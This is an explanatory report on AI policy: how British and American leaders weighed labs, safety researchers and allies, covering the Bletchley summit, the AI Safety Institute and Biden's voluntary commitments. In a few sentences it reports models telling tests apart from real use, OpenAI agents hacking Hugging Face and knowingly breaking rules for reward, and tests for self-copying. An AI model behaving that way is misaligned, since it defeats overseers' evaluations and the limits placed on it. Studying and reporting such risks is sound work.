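# How national leaders weigh AI companies, safety experts and allies when AI is called a threat to human survival

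## What national leaders decide about AI and who tries to persuade them

Since about 2023, presidents and prime ministers have had to decide whether officials should test new advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models before the public can use them, which countries may buy the chips that train them, and how much of this to write into law. AI companies, researchers who study the technology's dangers, and allied governments all try to influence those decisions. Some advisers, including people who run leading AI companies, say that AI could end human control of the world or human life. Others say that the danger to the nation is letting China build the most powerful systems first. Governments in London, Washington, Paris, New Delhi and Beijing have reached different conclusions, and some have since changed their positions.

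### The basic terms

Much of the argument is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which has no agreed definition. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines it as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a lower bar, requiring only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has spoken of a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) lists that phrase among definitions that fail, partly because it leaves out physical tasks. An adviser who tells a leader that AGI is two years away may have the educated adult in mind, while the leader pictures a machine that beats the best expert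 in every field. Rendall and colleagues report that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few think it has already arrived. Some of that spread must come from experts defining AGI differently.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest it might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice. In the United States the word now has a second meaning. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on 29 September 2026 that President Donald Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the order gives the new term the definition that American law already gave to AI. Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that "artificial" made the technology sound fake.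 So an American official who speaks of "super intelligence" may mean an ordinary chatbot rather than the much more capable AI that researchers still call "superintelligence".

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and a frontier lab is a company that builds such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

Safety researchers worry most about loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, defines this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes both people passively ceding control and systems actively undermining it. The remedy depends on which of the two a leader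 fears. A test before release might catch a model that resists shutdown, but it would not stop a ministry from slowly coming to depend on a model for its decisions.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is, so they cannot give leaders a settled answer. Bengio and colleagues describe three conditions for active loss of control: a system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must deploy it where it has the chance. Some experts consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour first. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems posed no immediate risk of this kind. That summer OpenAI agents hacked into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence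 that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review published in October 2026, still found only "weak plausibility" for loss-of-control scenarios, though it also supported continued monitoring.

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing a better AI system, which in turn designs a better one. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people and computers, though it is commonly pictured as a single program rewriting its own code. Its defining feature is that each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. AI that helps researchers work faster does not by itself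 prove that such a loop is running. With little human involvement, the loop could produce what *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls an "explosive" transition from AGI to superintelligence. Conitzer writes that companies are starting to pursue recursive self-improvement. The prospect feeds both of the main fears in this debate, that AI development could become too fast for people to supervise and that a rival's lead of a few months could become permanent.

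### What a leader can do

A summit is the easiest tool for leaders to use. Britain held the first one on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi hosted later ones. Summits produce declarations and company pledges, with no specific penalty for breaking them. They can also produce shared information, and the *International AI Safety Report* is the main example.

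Testing institutes give a government its own facts about AI. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute (AISI) in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Unless the law compels companies to provide access, these institutes can test only what the companies agree to show them. The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release.

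An American president can issue an executive order, which instructs federal agencies and takes effect without a vote in Congress. The next president can cancel it just as quickly, and it cannot override a statute. Stanciuc noted that even the order on "super intelligence" applies only as far as the law allows. Export controls, which require a government licence before a product or technology may reach foreign countries or foreign persons, are harder to use because they bind companies at home but do much of their damage abroad, sometimes to allies. Legislation is the most binding option and takes the longest. The European Union has its AI Act, which an AI Office in the European Commission helps carry out. A treaty needs foreign partners as well as approval at home. By early 2026, few leaders had gone far down this list. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published or updated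 safety frameworks during 2025 and found that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to make some practices legal requirements.

Deciding when to act is also difficult. Governments may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for firm data. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

### What each group wants and what it can withhold

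Companies want freedom to build and sell, along with chips, electricity and, in some cases, rules that apply equally to their competitors. They can offer investment, access to their models and technical knowledge, or withhold them, for example by putting the next data centre in another country or declining to let government testers in. Their knowledge may give them the most influence. Most leading developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, so a minister who wants to know what an unreleased system can do usually has to ask the firm that hopes to sell it.

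Safety researchers want testing and limits on dangerous uses, and some also want slower development. They offer warnings and the skill to design tests, but they have much less to withhold than the companies do. A researcher can refuse to endorse a policy or to work for a government institute, but neither refusal would close a factory, so publicity matters more to researchers than to companies.

Allied governments want access to the best models and a say in the rules. They bring markets, a place in the supply chain and the possibility of joint action. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and buyers can get around export controls if other producing countries do not join them. An ally with a large market can also set its own conditions for foreign companies that sell there.

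These groups overlap a good deal. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a 2023 statement that named extinction from AI as a global priority. Staff of Britain's AI Security Institute served in the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the firms that reviewed it. Its senior advisers disagreed about the danger: they included Geoffrey Hinton, who has warned of an AI takeover, and Arvind Narayanan, who has argued that AI is a normal technology. Companies also differ in emphasis. Some lab heads talk of extinction, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, called in August 2026 for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Saying that a leader "listened to industry" or "listened to the experts" is therefore more informative if the companies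 or experts are named.

### Two ways of calling AI a threat to survival

People who use the existential-risk framing say AI itself could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Those who use the race framing say the danger is that a rival state gets ahead. Both groups talk about survival, but they can give a leader opposite advice on questions such as whether to delay a release for testing.

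The framing of AI as a race with China has had strong official backing in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his adviser David Sacks has also invoked the race with China. Members of Congress often use the argument to oppose regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

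Critics dispute the premise of a US-China race for dominance. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes the charge that the story of this race began as a fiction, that many who promote it stand to gain from investment or lighter rules, and that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. A year later, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence. This weakens the race argument but does not refute it, since a government may reasonably fear a rival's lead even if the rival did not set out to race. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), scholars also tend to reject the label "arms race" for AI as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon, though they accept that there could be an arms race in its military uses.

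Rendall and colleagues argue against racing because it brings three dangers at once: the rival may win, fear of a shift in power may start a war, and haste may weaken safety practices until nobody controls the result. The first two are old worries in international relations, while the third would also harm the winner. Advocates of racing can reply that one country's restraint does nothing if the other keeps going, and much of the dispute is about whether the other side would slow down too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a model of technology races in which even investment in safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

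The two framings can lead to the same policy. Export controls on chips, for example, can appeal to someone who fears China because they slow China down, and to someone who fears loss of control because a longer lead leaves time for testing. Observers therefore cannot tell from such a policy alone which fear motivated the leader who adopted it.

### How a danger becomes grounds for unusual measures

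Political scientists use the term "securitisation" for the process by which an issue comes to count as a threat to survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the classic version in 1998, and E-International Relations' *Racism and the Politics of Fear at the US-Mexico Border* gives their definition. A speaker presents something as an existential threat to a thing that people value, and thereby wins "endorsement of emergency measures beyond rules that would otherwise bind". The audience has to agree, and in a later wording by Buzan and Wæver, given in Stritzel (2007), the speech succeeds only when it builds a shared understanding within a political community.

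The existential-risk framing presents AI as a threat to humanity, while the race framing presents a foreign state as a threat to the nation. The race framing starts with an advantage because national leaders answer to their own nation, and humanity as a whole doesn't elect them. The two framings also support different unusual measures. One would expect the existential-risk framing to lead to compulsory tests or a halt to some kinds of training. The race framing often leads to the removal of rules, so talk of mortal danger can leave AI less regulated than before. The Trump administration, for example, has spoken of its determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers".

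The theory's weak point is its account of the audience. The review article *'Securitization' revisited* finds that the theory's founders never made clear how an observer can tell that an audience has accepted a threat. One scholar proposed a change of policy as the sign, but policies change by degrees. There may also be several audiences. In 2003 the British prime minister Tony Blair failed to win over public opinion on the invasion of Iraq but still obtained the formal agreement he needed from Parliament. A leader acting on AI may likewise need a legislature's approval for one measure and only the companies' consent for another. The theory does not address whether a threat is real. It is useful mainly for distinguishing a speech about extinction that led to binding action from one that led only to a communiqué.

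### Bargaining at home and abroad at once

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares a leader in international talks to a player at two tables, one with foreign counterparts and the other with legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers. A move that makes sense at the first table may be ruinous at the second. Putnam calls the international agreements that would win enough support at home the leader's "win-set". Two governments can agree only where their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make a deal more likely. But a small win-set can help a negotiator, who can say truthfully that the people at home would never accept more. During the Panama Canal talks, the American secretary of state told the Panamanians several times that the treaty had to satisfy at least 67 senators.

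An international agreement can fail at home even if no parliament votes it down. Putnam's example is a debtor country whose government agrees an austerity programme with the International Monetary Fund, but whose labour unions withhold the cooperation it needs. AI companies can be in the same position as those unions. A president may promise allies that American models will undergo joint testing, but cannot deliver if the labs refuse access and no law compels them. Putnam calls this "involuntary defection", as distinct from deliberate cheating, though a suspicious partner may find it hard to tell the two apart. His account does not quite fit leaders outside the United States and China, because many of the companies they most need to persuade are foreign and could be counted as part of both the domestic and the international negotiations, or of neither.

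Foreign pressure can also help a leader at home. At the Bonn summit of 1978, the German chancellor Helmut Schmidt agreed to extra public spending and tax measures worth 1 percent of national output. As part of the same deal, President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices and Japan promised faster growth. In Putnam's account, a faction in each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding but could not have won alone. An AI minister who wants binding tests but cannot get them through the cabinet might have good reason to welcome an ally's demand for them.

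### When a delay is worth its price

A short calculation shows where advisers part company. Suppose a leader can make companies hold back each new model for some months of testing. The delay pays if

Restricting AI is worthwhile for a national leader if it reduces the expected loss from an AI catastrophe by more than the economic cost plus the increase in expected loss from a rival taking the lead. Each change in expected loss is the change in the event's probability multiplied by the loss if it happens.

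Suppose, using invented numbers, that the delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and raises the chance that a rival takes the lead by 10 points. Count the loss from a rival's lead as 1 and the economic cost as 0.01 on the same scale, and write C for the loss from a catastrophe. The leader should order the delay only if 0.01 × C > 0.10 × 1 + 0.01, which gives C > 11. A catastrophe would therefore have to be more than 11 times as bad as the rival's lead, which is easy to accept for someone comparing human extinction with temporarily falling behind.

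If an adviser persuades the leader that a rival's lead would be as final as the catastrophe, both losses take the same enormous value V, and the condition becomes 0.01 × V > 0.10 × V + 0.01. Dividing by V gives 0.01 > 0.10 + 0.01/V, where the last term, the economic cost, is close to zero because V is so large. The result then depends on the two changes in probability, 1 percentage point against 10, and the delay loses. An advocate of racing therefore doesn't need to deny that AI could kill everyone, only to convince the leader that defeat by China would be equally bad.

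The result depends on probabilities that nobody has measured. Conitzer argues that there are not yet even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes of recursive self-improvement. The probabilities also depend on what other governments do. If the rival agreed to the same delay, its chance of leading might rise by half a percentage point instead of 10, and the delay would be the better choice even if the two losses were equal. The two sides of the inequality are also linked. An adviser who thinks Chinese developers are less careful than American ones will think a Chinese lead could itself cause catastrophe, which counts against the delay, while Rendall and colleagues would say that racing makes catastrophe more likely whoever leads.

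### How far to trust the evidence about leaders' reasons

No leader has published a calculation like that one. The firmest evidence is the public record of speeches, orders, laws and signed declarations. These sources are reliable about what a leader decided and how binding it was, but much weaker about the reasons, because leaders also use the reasons they give in public to influence others. Chancellor Schmidt posed as reluctant to the end in 1978, and only his closest advisers suspected that he privately favoured the policy, so anyone who relied on his speeches would have concluded the opposite.

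Press reports of private conversations can correct the picture given by public statements, though they are less certain. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces one such report about President Joe Biden's officials. The journalists wrote that, whatever the officials said in public, "every background conversation" came back to China, and that the officials privately described every move as calculated to keep China from winning. If that is right, the idea of a race with China shaped American policy more than the public talk of safety suggested. But officials who speak on background choose what to reveal, outsiders cannot check the conversations, and a remark about what mattered to the staff does not establish what moved the president.

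The rest is inference, usually from timing. A company asks for something, a leader grants it a week later, and an observer concludes that the request worked. But the leader may have intended to do it anyway. Showing influence means showing that the decision would otherwise have been different, and Putnam concedes that such claims are harder to establish, even for Bonn, where the research came out eight years after the event and drew on insiders' accounts. Those insiders disagreed. One Japanese finance official put the cause at "Seventy percent foreign pressure, 30 percent internal politics", while a trade ministry official guessed fifty-fifty. The AI decisions date from 2023 or later, and for most of them there is still little testimony from insiders.

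## Britain in 2023: Rishi Sunak, the Bletchley summit and the AI Safety Institute

Rishi Sunak's government started 2023 intending to regulate AI lightly. Its white paper (a formal statement of policy) of 29 March, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), set out five principles for existing regulators to apply, including safety and fairness, but did not legally require them to do so. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword that legislating too early would risk "placing undue burdens on businesses". *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of British AI policy, connects this approach to stagnant investment, high inflation and Sunak's hope that technology would bring growth. His government also promised £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which was originally meant to give Britain its own AI capabilities and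 spread the use of reliable models.

In the same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI developers for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories also asked governments for new regulators dedicated to AI, strict certification and rules on who pays when AI causes harm. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and a British technology entrepreneur, Ian Hogarth. Damian Collins, a Conservative MP, cited the letter in the House of Commons and argued that companies should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe, but the government kept to the approach in its white paper.

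### The meeting of 24 May

Eight weeks later Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. Their joint statement, published in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), said they had discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". Downing Street had not acknowledged an existential danger in those terms before, though in 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, had asked the United Nations whether AI would mean "pink-eyed terminators". Blewett (2023), in *Sunak and AI leaders discuss ‘existential threats’ and disinformation fears*, observed that Sunak had been hardening his tone since the white paper. The policy had hardly changed. The statement defended the white paper's "agile" approach, and the safety measures it mentioned were voluntary ones that the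 labs were considering. Two days later Sunak met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, and according to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) they discussed growth in the technology industry.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives the fullest account of the 24 May meeting. After a polite discussion of economic opportunities, Sunak surprised his three visitors by turning to the risks. Two people with knowledge of the meeting told TIME that he wanted to know why the three had signed a declaration ranking AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He then got each of them to agree to let British officials test new models before release.

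That account has a problem with dates. The declaration it describes is almost certainly the one-sentence extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The three men may have already signed it and Sunak may have known, or TIME's sources, speaking more than a year later, may have confused two conversations. The official statement of 24 May also does not mention access to unreleased models, only that the labs would work closely with the taskforce. Sunak announced the promise of access on 12 June.

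### Who persuaded Sunak

Sunak said he was responding to warnings from the people building the technology. In June he told a London technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI" were warning of extreme risks. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, delivered at the Royal Society on 26 October, Sunak (2023) quoted the extinction statement in full and argued that leaders had to act when so many of the biggest developers were giving such warnings. This explanation was also convenient, because a prime minister who wants to look friendly to business takes little risk in repeating what business leaders have told him. Still, the order of events fits his account. The pause letter came out in the same month as the white paper and had no visible effect on government policy, while the new language appeared on the day the lab heads came to Downing Street. But much else happened that May, including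 the resignation from Google of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who wanted to speak freely about the dangers, so timing alone cannot show whether the lab heads caused the change.

Sunak could endorse the extinction statement without committing to any policy, because its single sentence only named a priority. Meeting the pause letter's demands would have meant confronting the companies, and he adopted none of the main ones.

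Accounts differ on who thought of the summit. Ritchie and colleagues, relying on a 2024 press report, say the three lab heads argued in May that Britain could lead an international summit on governing AI. TIME reports that Sunak invited them to a summit his government was already planning. A House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit in London in 2018. Either way, the lab heads wanted international coordination under a friendly host, and Sunak wanted Britain to be what he called the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation".

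Hogarth is the clearest case of a safety advocate gaining a position of influence. He had signed the pause letter and had written of the competition to build AGI, "We are not powerless to slow down this race". In June Sunak put him in charge of the taskforce and turned its work towards safety. By Hogarth's account, the department then employed one full-time researcher with experience of frontier AI, and within 18 weeks his team had a combined 150 years of such experience. He gained the means to test models, but not the power to slow their development. The government had promised the taskforce's £100 million before the May meeting, so the talk of existential danger changed the taskforce's purpose without adding to its budget.

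Matt Clifford, a technology investor who represented the prime minister in preparing the summit, published five objectives for it in September. The first was a shared understanding of frontier risks and the need for action. Others covered international collaboration and measures that individual organisations should take. None of the five was to pass a law. The objectives show what Clifford organised, but not what he advised Sunak in private.

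### The invitation to China

Whether to invite China was the hardest decision about the guest list. Ritchie and colleagues report that hawks in the Conservative Party opposed an invitation, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, and nobody was sure that China would come. Sunak answered the critics in his October speech by arguing that any serious AI strategy had to include trying to bring in every leading AI power. After the summit, Sunak (2023) recalled in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* that some had said Britain should not invite China and others that no agreement with China was possible. He named nobody, and he could have meant allies who had doubts as well as members of his own party.

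The organisers handled China's attendance by dividing the summit in two. China attended on 1 November, when the governments issued a general declaration. In *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, Kinnard (2023) reported that China did not attend the second day, which the British reserved for a small group of countries "with shared values". Governments and companies discussed testing for national security risks that day. Sunak could therefore claim both American and Chinese support for the declaration, and his allies did not have to discuss security tests in front of Chinese officials. But the more practical half of the summit left out the second AI power, so his argument for inviting China applied only to the declaration.

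### What governments and companies agreed

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its central sentence on danger describes "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in the most capable models. The declaration also mentions "unintended issues of control", but it does not use the words "extinction" or "existential". About two weeks earlier, Fortune (2023) had described a draft, citing an unnamed source. Differences between that draft and the final text suggest some of what was negotiated. "Clear evaluation metrics" became "appropriate" ones, and "dangerous capabilities" in some narrow AI systems became "capabilities that cause harm".

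The declaration creates no enforceable duties. Governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans, and they recognise that their approaches may differ with national circumstances. In terms of securitisation theory, 28 governments accepted that a grave danger might exist but endorsed no emergency measure against it. Still, Washington and Beijing had not previously signed the same description of the danger. Ritchie and colleagues call the declaration the first joint commitment by all the leading AI nations to address global AI risk.

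Sunak presented the second day's outcome as a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would test new models together before release. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the written record of that session, is more cautious. Ten countries, the European Union and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests. The governments accepted an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations take place, before and after release, for models "developed within their countries". Because most frontier developers were American, that wording gave Washington the first claim on testing their models. The record contains no commitment by any company to hand over a particular model by a particular date. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) described the agreement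 as non-binding. Perrigo (2023), in *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress*, noted that Sunak did not explain how, if at all, it differed from the promise he had announced in June.

Before the summit, the government published 42 safety practices and asked the leading labs how they intended to apply them, and the largest labs, including Meta, published policies in reply.

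The AI Safety Institute was the most durable result. Sunak announced it in his October speech and turned the taskforce into a permanent body the following week, keeping the taskforce's £100 million in funding. TIME put that at about ten times the budget of the American institute that the Biden administration announced the same week. The British institute's purpose was "to minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* lists four kinds of risk it would evaluate: misuse, effects on society, the safety and security of the systems themselves, and loss of control. A founding description held by the UK Parliament states that the institute "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation". According to Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI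 Safety* (2025), seven more countries had founded such institutes by late 2025, but the British one was still the only one with good resources.

Sunak also wanted a scientific panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report on what frontier AI can do and how it might go wrong, and Britain commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it (UK government, *"State of the Science" Report*, 2023). This became the *International AI Safety Report*. Sunak secured further summits in South Korea and France.

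### Why Sunak declined to legislate

In October, Sunak gave two reasons for waiting to regulate AI. One was a "point of principle", that Britain should encourage innovation. The other was that he doubted anyone could write sensible laws for a technology the government did not "yet fully understand". The institute was meant to provide that understanding. He also told his audience that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk of extinction and that some experts thought it would never happen, which would mean there was little danger in waiting.

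Not understanding how AI models work is a good reason not to prescribe how developers should build them, but Parliament could still have required developers to show unreleased models to the institute. In the same speech Sunak complained that the only people testing AI were the companies developing it, who should not be "marking their own homework". Yet he let those companies decide whether anyone else could test their models. An American order signed that week at least obliged developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

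The government had already rejected an AI law in its white paper eight weeks before the lab heads came to Downing Street, so they apparently did not need to talk Sunak out of one. Their cooperation made the refusal easier to defend, because he could point to testing without legislation. He may also have feared driving companies away. This is an inference, but he did say in October that leading on safe AI would attract jobs and investment.

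Sunak's critics thought his policy did not match his warnings. Peter Kyle, the Labour opposition's technology spokesman, said it was not good enough for an "inaction man" to refuse to rush after telling the public about risks "which could end our way of life". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, had already dismissed the white paper's approach as "toothless exhortation". By February 2024 the government had shifted a little and expected that all countries would "in time" want mandatory measures for the most capable systems. But it set no date and introduced no bill before Sunak lost office that July.

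### Who was in the room

About 100 people attended the summit. One of them, Vidushi Marda of the non-profit REAL ML, asked why the civil society groups present were mostly British and American. She told Perrigo that most of the important decisions were "pretty opaque to us, even though we are in the room". Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group, also alleged "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reported experts' complaints that catastrophic but speculative risks were crowding out harms that AI was already causing. Kamala Harris, the American vice president, made a similar point in London during the summit when she called for action on "the full spectrum" of risks.

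The UK government responded to criticism of the guest list by pointing, in the chair's summary of the summit, to earlier discussions with a broader group, including events at the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and TechUK, an industry association. This answers the charge that nobody else was consulted, but it does little to address Marda's complaint, which concerned decisions taken behind closed doors and people outside Britain and America. The critics made some headway on the summit's subject matter. Kak welcomed a late widening of the agenda to nearer-term risks, and the declaration has passages on bias, privacy and fairness.

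"Industry capture" seems to me too strong a term for what happened, though the companies benefited. They faced no law or pause. On the eve of the summit, Donelan told technology executives at Google DeepMind's headquarters that the biggest risk was missing AI's opportunities, while protesters who wanted a pause stood outside the gate.

Yet the government also pressed the labs for more access than they wanted to give, and some of those most worried about AI approved of the result. Connor Leahy, who runs the safety company Conjecture, called the summit "really phenomenal" and said such gatherings lay the groundwork for policy made elsewhere. In *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, a think tank, Gill (2023) judged the package to be near the upper end of what had seemed plausible two weeks earlier. Gill was less impressed by Sunak's onstage interview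 with Musk, in which the prime minister sought Musk's approval for inviting China.

### Whether the labs opened their models

In June, Sunak announced a promise of "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". A company could arguably give "priority" access without showing an unreleased model. TIME found that a small team in Downing Street was still working out what the phrase meant after Sunak announced it.

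Officials first asked the labs for their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. With the weights, testers can examine a model's inner workings instead of only asking it questions. The labs refused because weights are their most valuable property and other governments would have asked for the same. The government dropped the request once it saw that a chat interface was enough for its planned tests, and officials privately conceded that asking had been a mistake. They had concluded that staying on good terms with the labs mattered more than pressing them, since the institute had no other way to access the models.

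Testing on a company's own computers also raised the worry that staff could watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. In a compromise, the labs agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers agreed to enter no classified information and used harmless substitutes instead. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, explained that a model able to give detailed experimental advice on a harmless virus could do so for a dangerous one.

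By January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All three came from labs that had made the original promise. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that when his company gave the institute access, the institute's staff were "just instantly running large-scale tests". These labs kept their promise at least in part, but three known cases in the 14 months after Bletchley is a small number for a "landmark agreement" with most of the industry. It is also hard to tell what the tests achieved, because the institute often did not publish its results or say whether a company had acted on them. Irving said that the science was too weak to rule out all risks.

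Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta pressed the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a danger, according to The Verge's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*, which summarised a Financial Times report. There was no good answer to the question about dangers, because nothing stopped a company from releasing a model that had done badly in the tests.

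Google DeepMind, the only leading lab with its headquarters in London, provided the clearest later test of the 2023 promise. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving the institute access, as TIME confirmed in *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge*. In their open letter, the lawmakers accused Google of breaking a different promise, made at the 2024 summit, to publish its models' capabilities and risk assessments. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (Nolan, 2025) also reported on the letter. The 2023 promise would have been harder to enforce, even in an open letter, because it named no models and set no deadlines.

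## The United States under Biden: company pledges, a safety order and chip controls

President Joe Biden's administration also asked AI companies for promises in summer 2023, but it went further than Sunak's government. It restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it ordered developers of the largest models to report to federal officials. Most of the large AI companies welcomed the promises and accepted the order. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips, publicly opposed the last export rule.

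### The promises of July 2023

In May 2023 Biden and Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI and told them that industry was responsible for the safety of its products. On 21 July those four companies, along with Amazon, Meta and Inflection, announced voluntary commitments. Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay ‘Vigilant’ on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) describes months of behind-the-scenes lobbying before the announcement. Nvidia, IBM, Palantir and five other companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

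The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the companies' eight promises. They promised that before major releases their own staff and independent experts would attack new models to find dangerous behaviour, a practice called red-teaming. The tests were to cover help with biological and chemical weapons, hacking, bias, and a model's capacity to copy itself, the item closest to loss of control. The companies also promised to share information about dangers with governments and each other, guard unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, mark AI-generated images and sound, report what their models can and cannot do, and study risks to society. The eighth promise was to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

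The promises about particular models applied only to those more powerful than any then on the market, which exempted GPT-4, its competitors and any new model that only matched GPT-4. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to each company's own best model, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The companies also remained free to decide whether to release a model. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text did not require senior executives to see the test results before deciding.

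Jeff Zients, Biden's chief of staff, explained why the White House began with promises. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), he said the government would need legislation "to hold the private sector accountable" and to hire enough experts, but the lesson of social media was to move fast. Congress had passed no such law, and a president could obtain promises without one. The text of the commitments describes them as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. Zients also told NPR that the White House would use every means it had to enforce them, though the story, carried by Michigan Public (2023), noted that there was no exact plan for companies that fell short. The Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers, but it would be difficult to prove that a company had broken a promise this vague.

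The promises may also have helped the companies avoid stricter rules. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) observed that draft bills in Congress went much further and that the commitments could become a reason to slow them down. Microsoft said it wanted to go further than the pledges, and its president, Brad Smith, endorsed a licensing regime for the most powerful models. Licensing might also have been easier for Microsoft to bear than for a smaller competitor.

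Safety researchers and civil liberties groups wanted binding rules too. The Center for AI Safety's *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety* strongly supported the promises. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, wrote in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises must lead to regulation. EPIC (2023), a privacy group, said voluntary commitments were "not enough when it comes to Big Tech". Allied governments had little visible part in this. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists 20 governments it consulted, including Britain and Japan, but not what any of them asked for.

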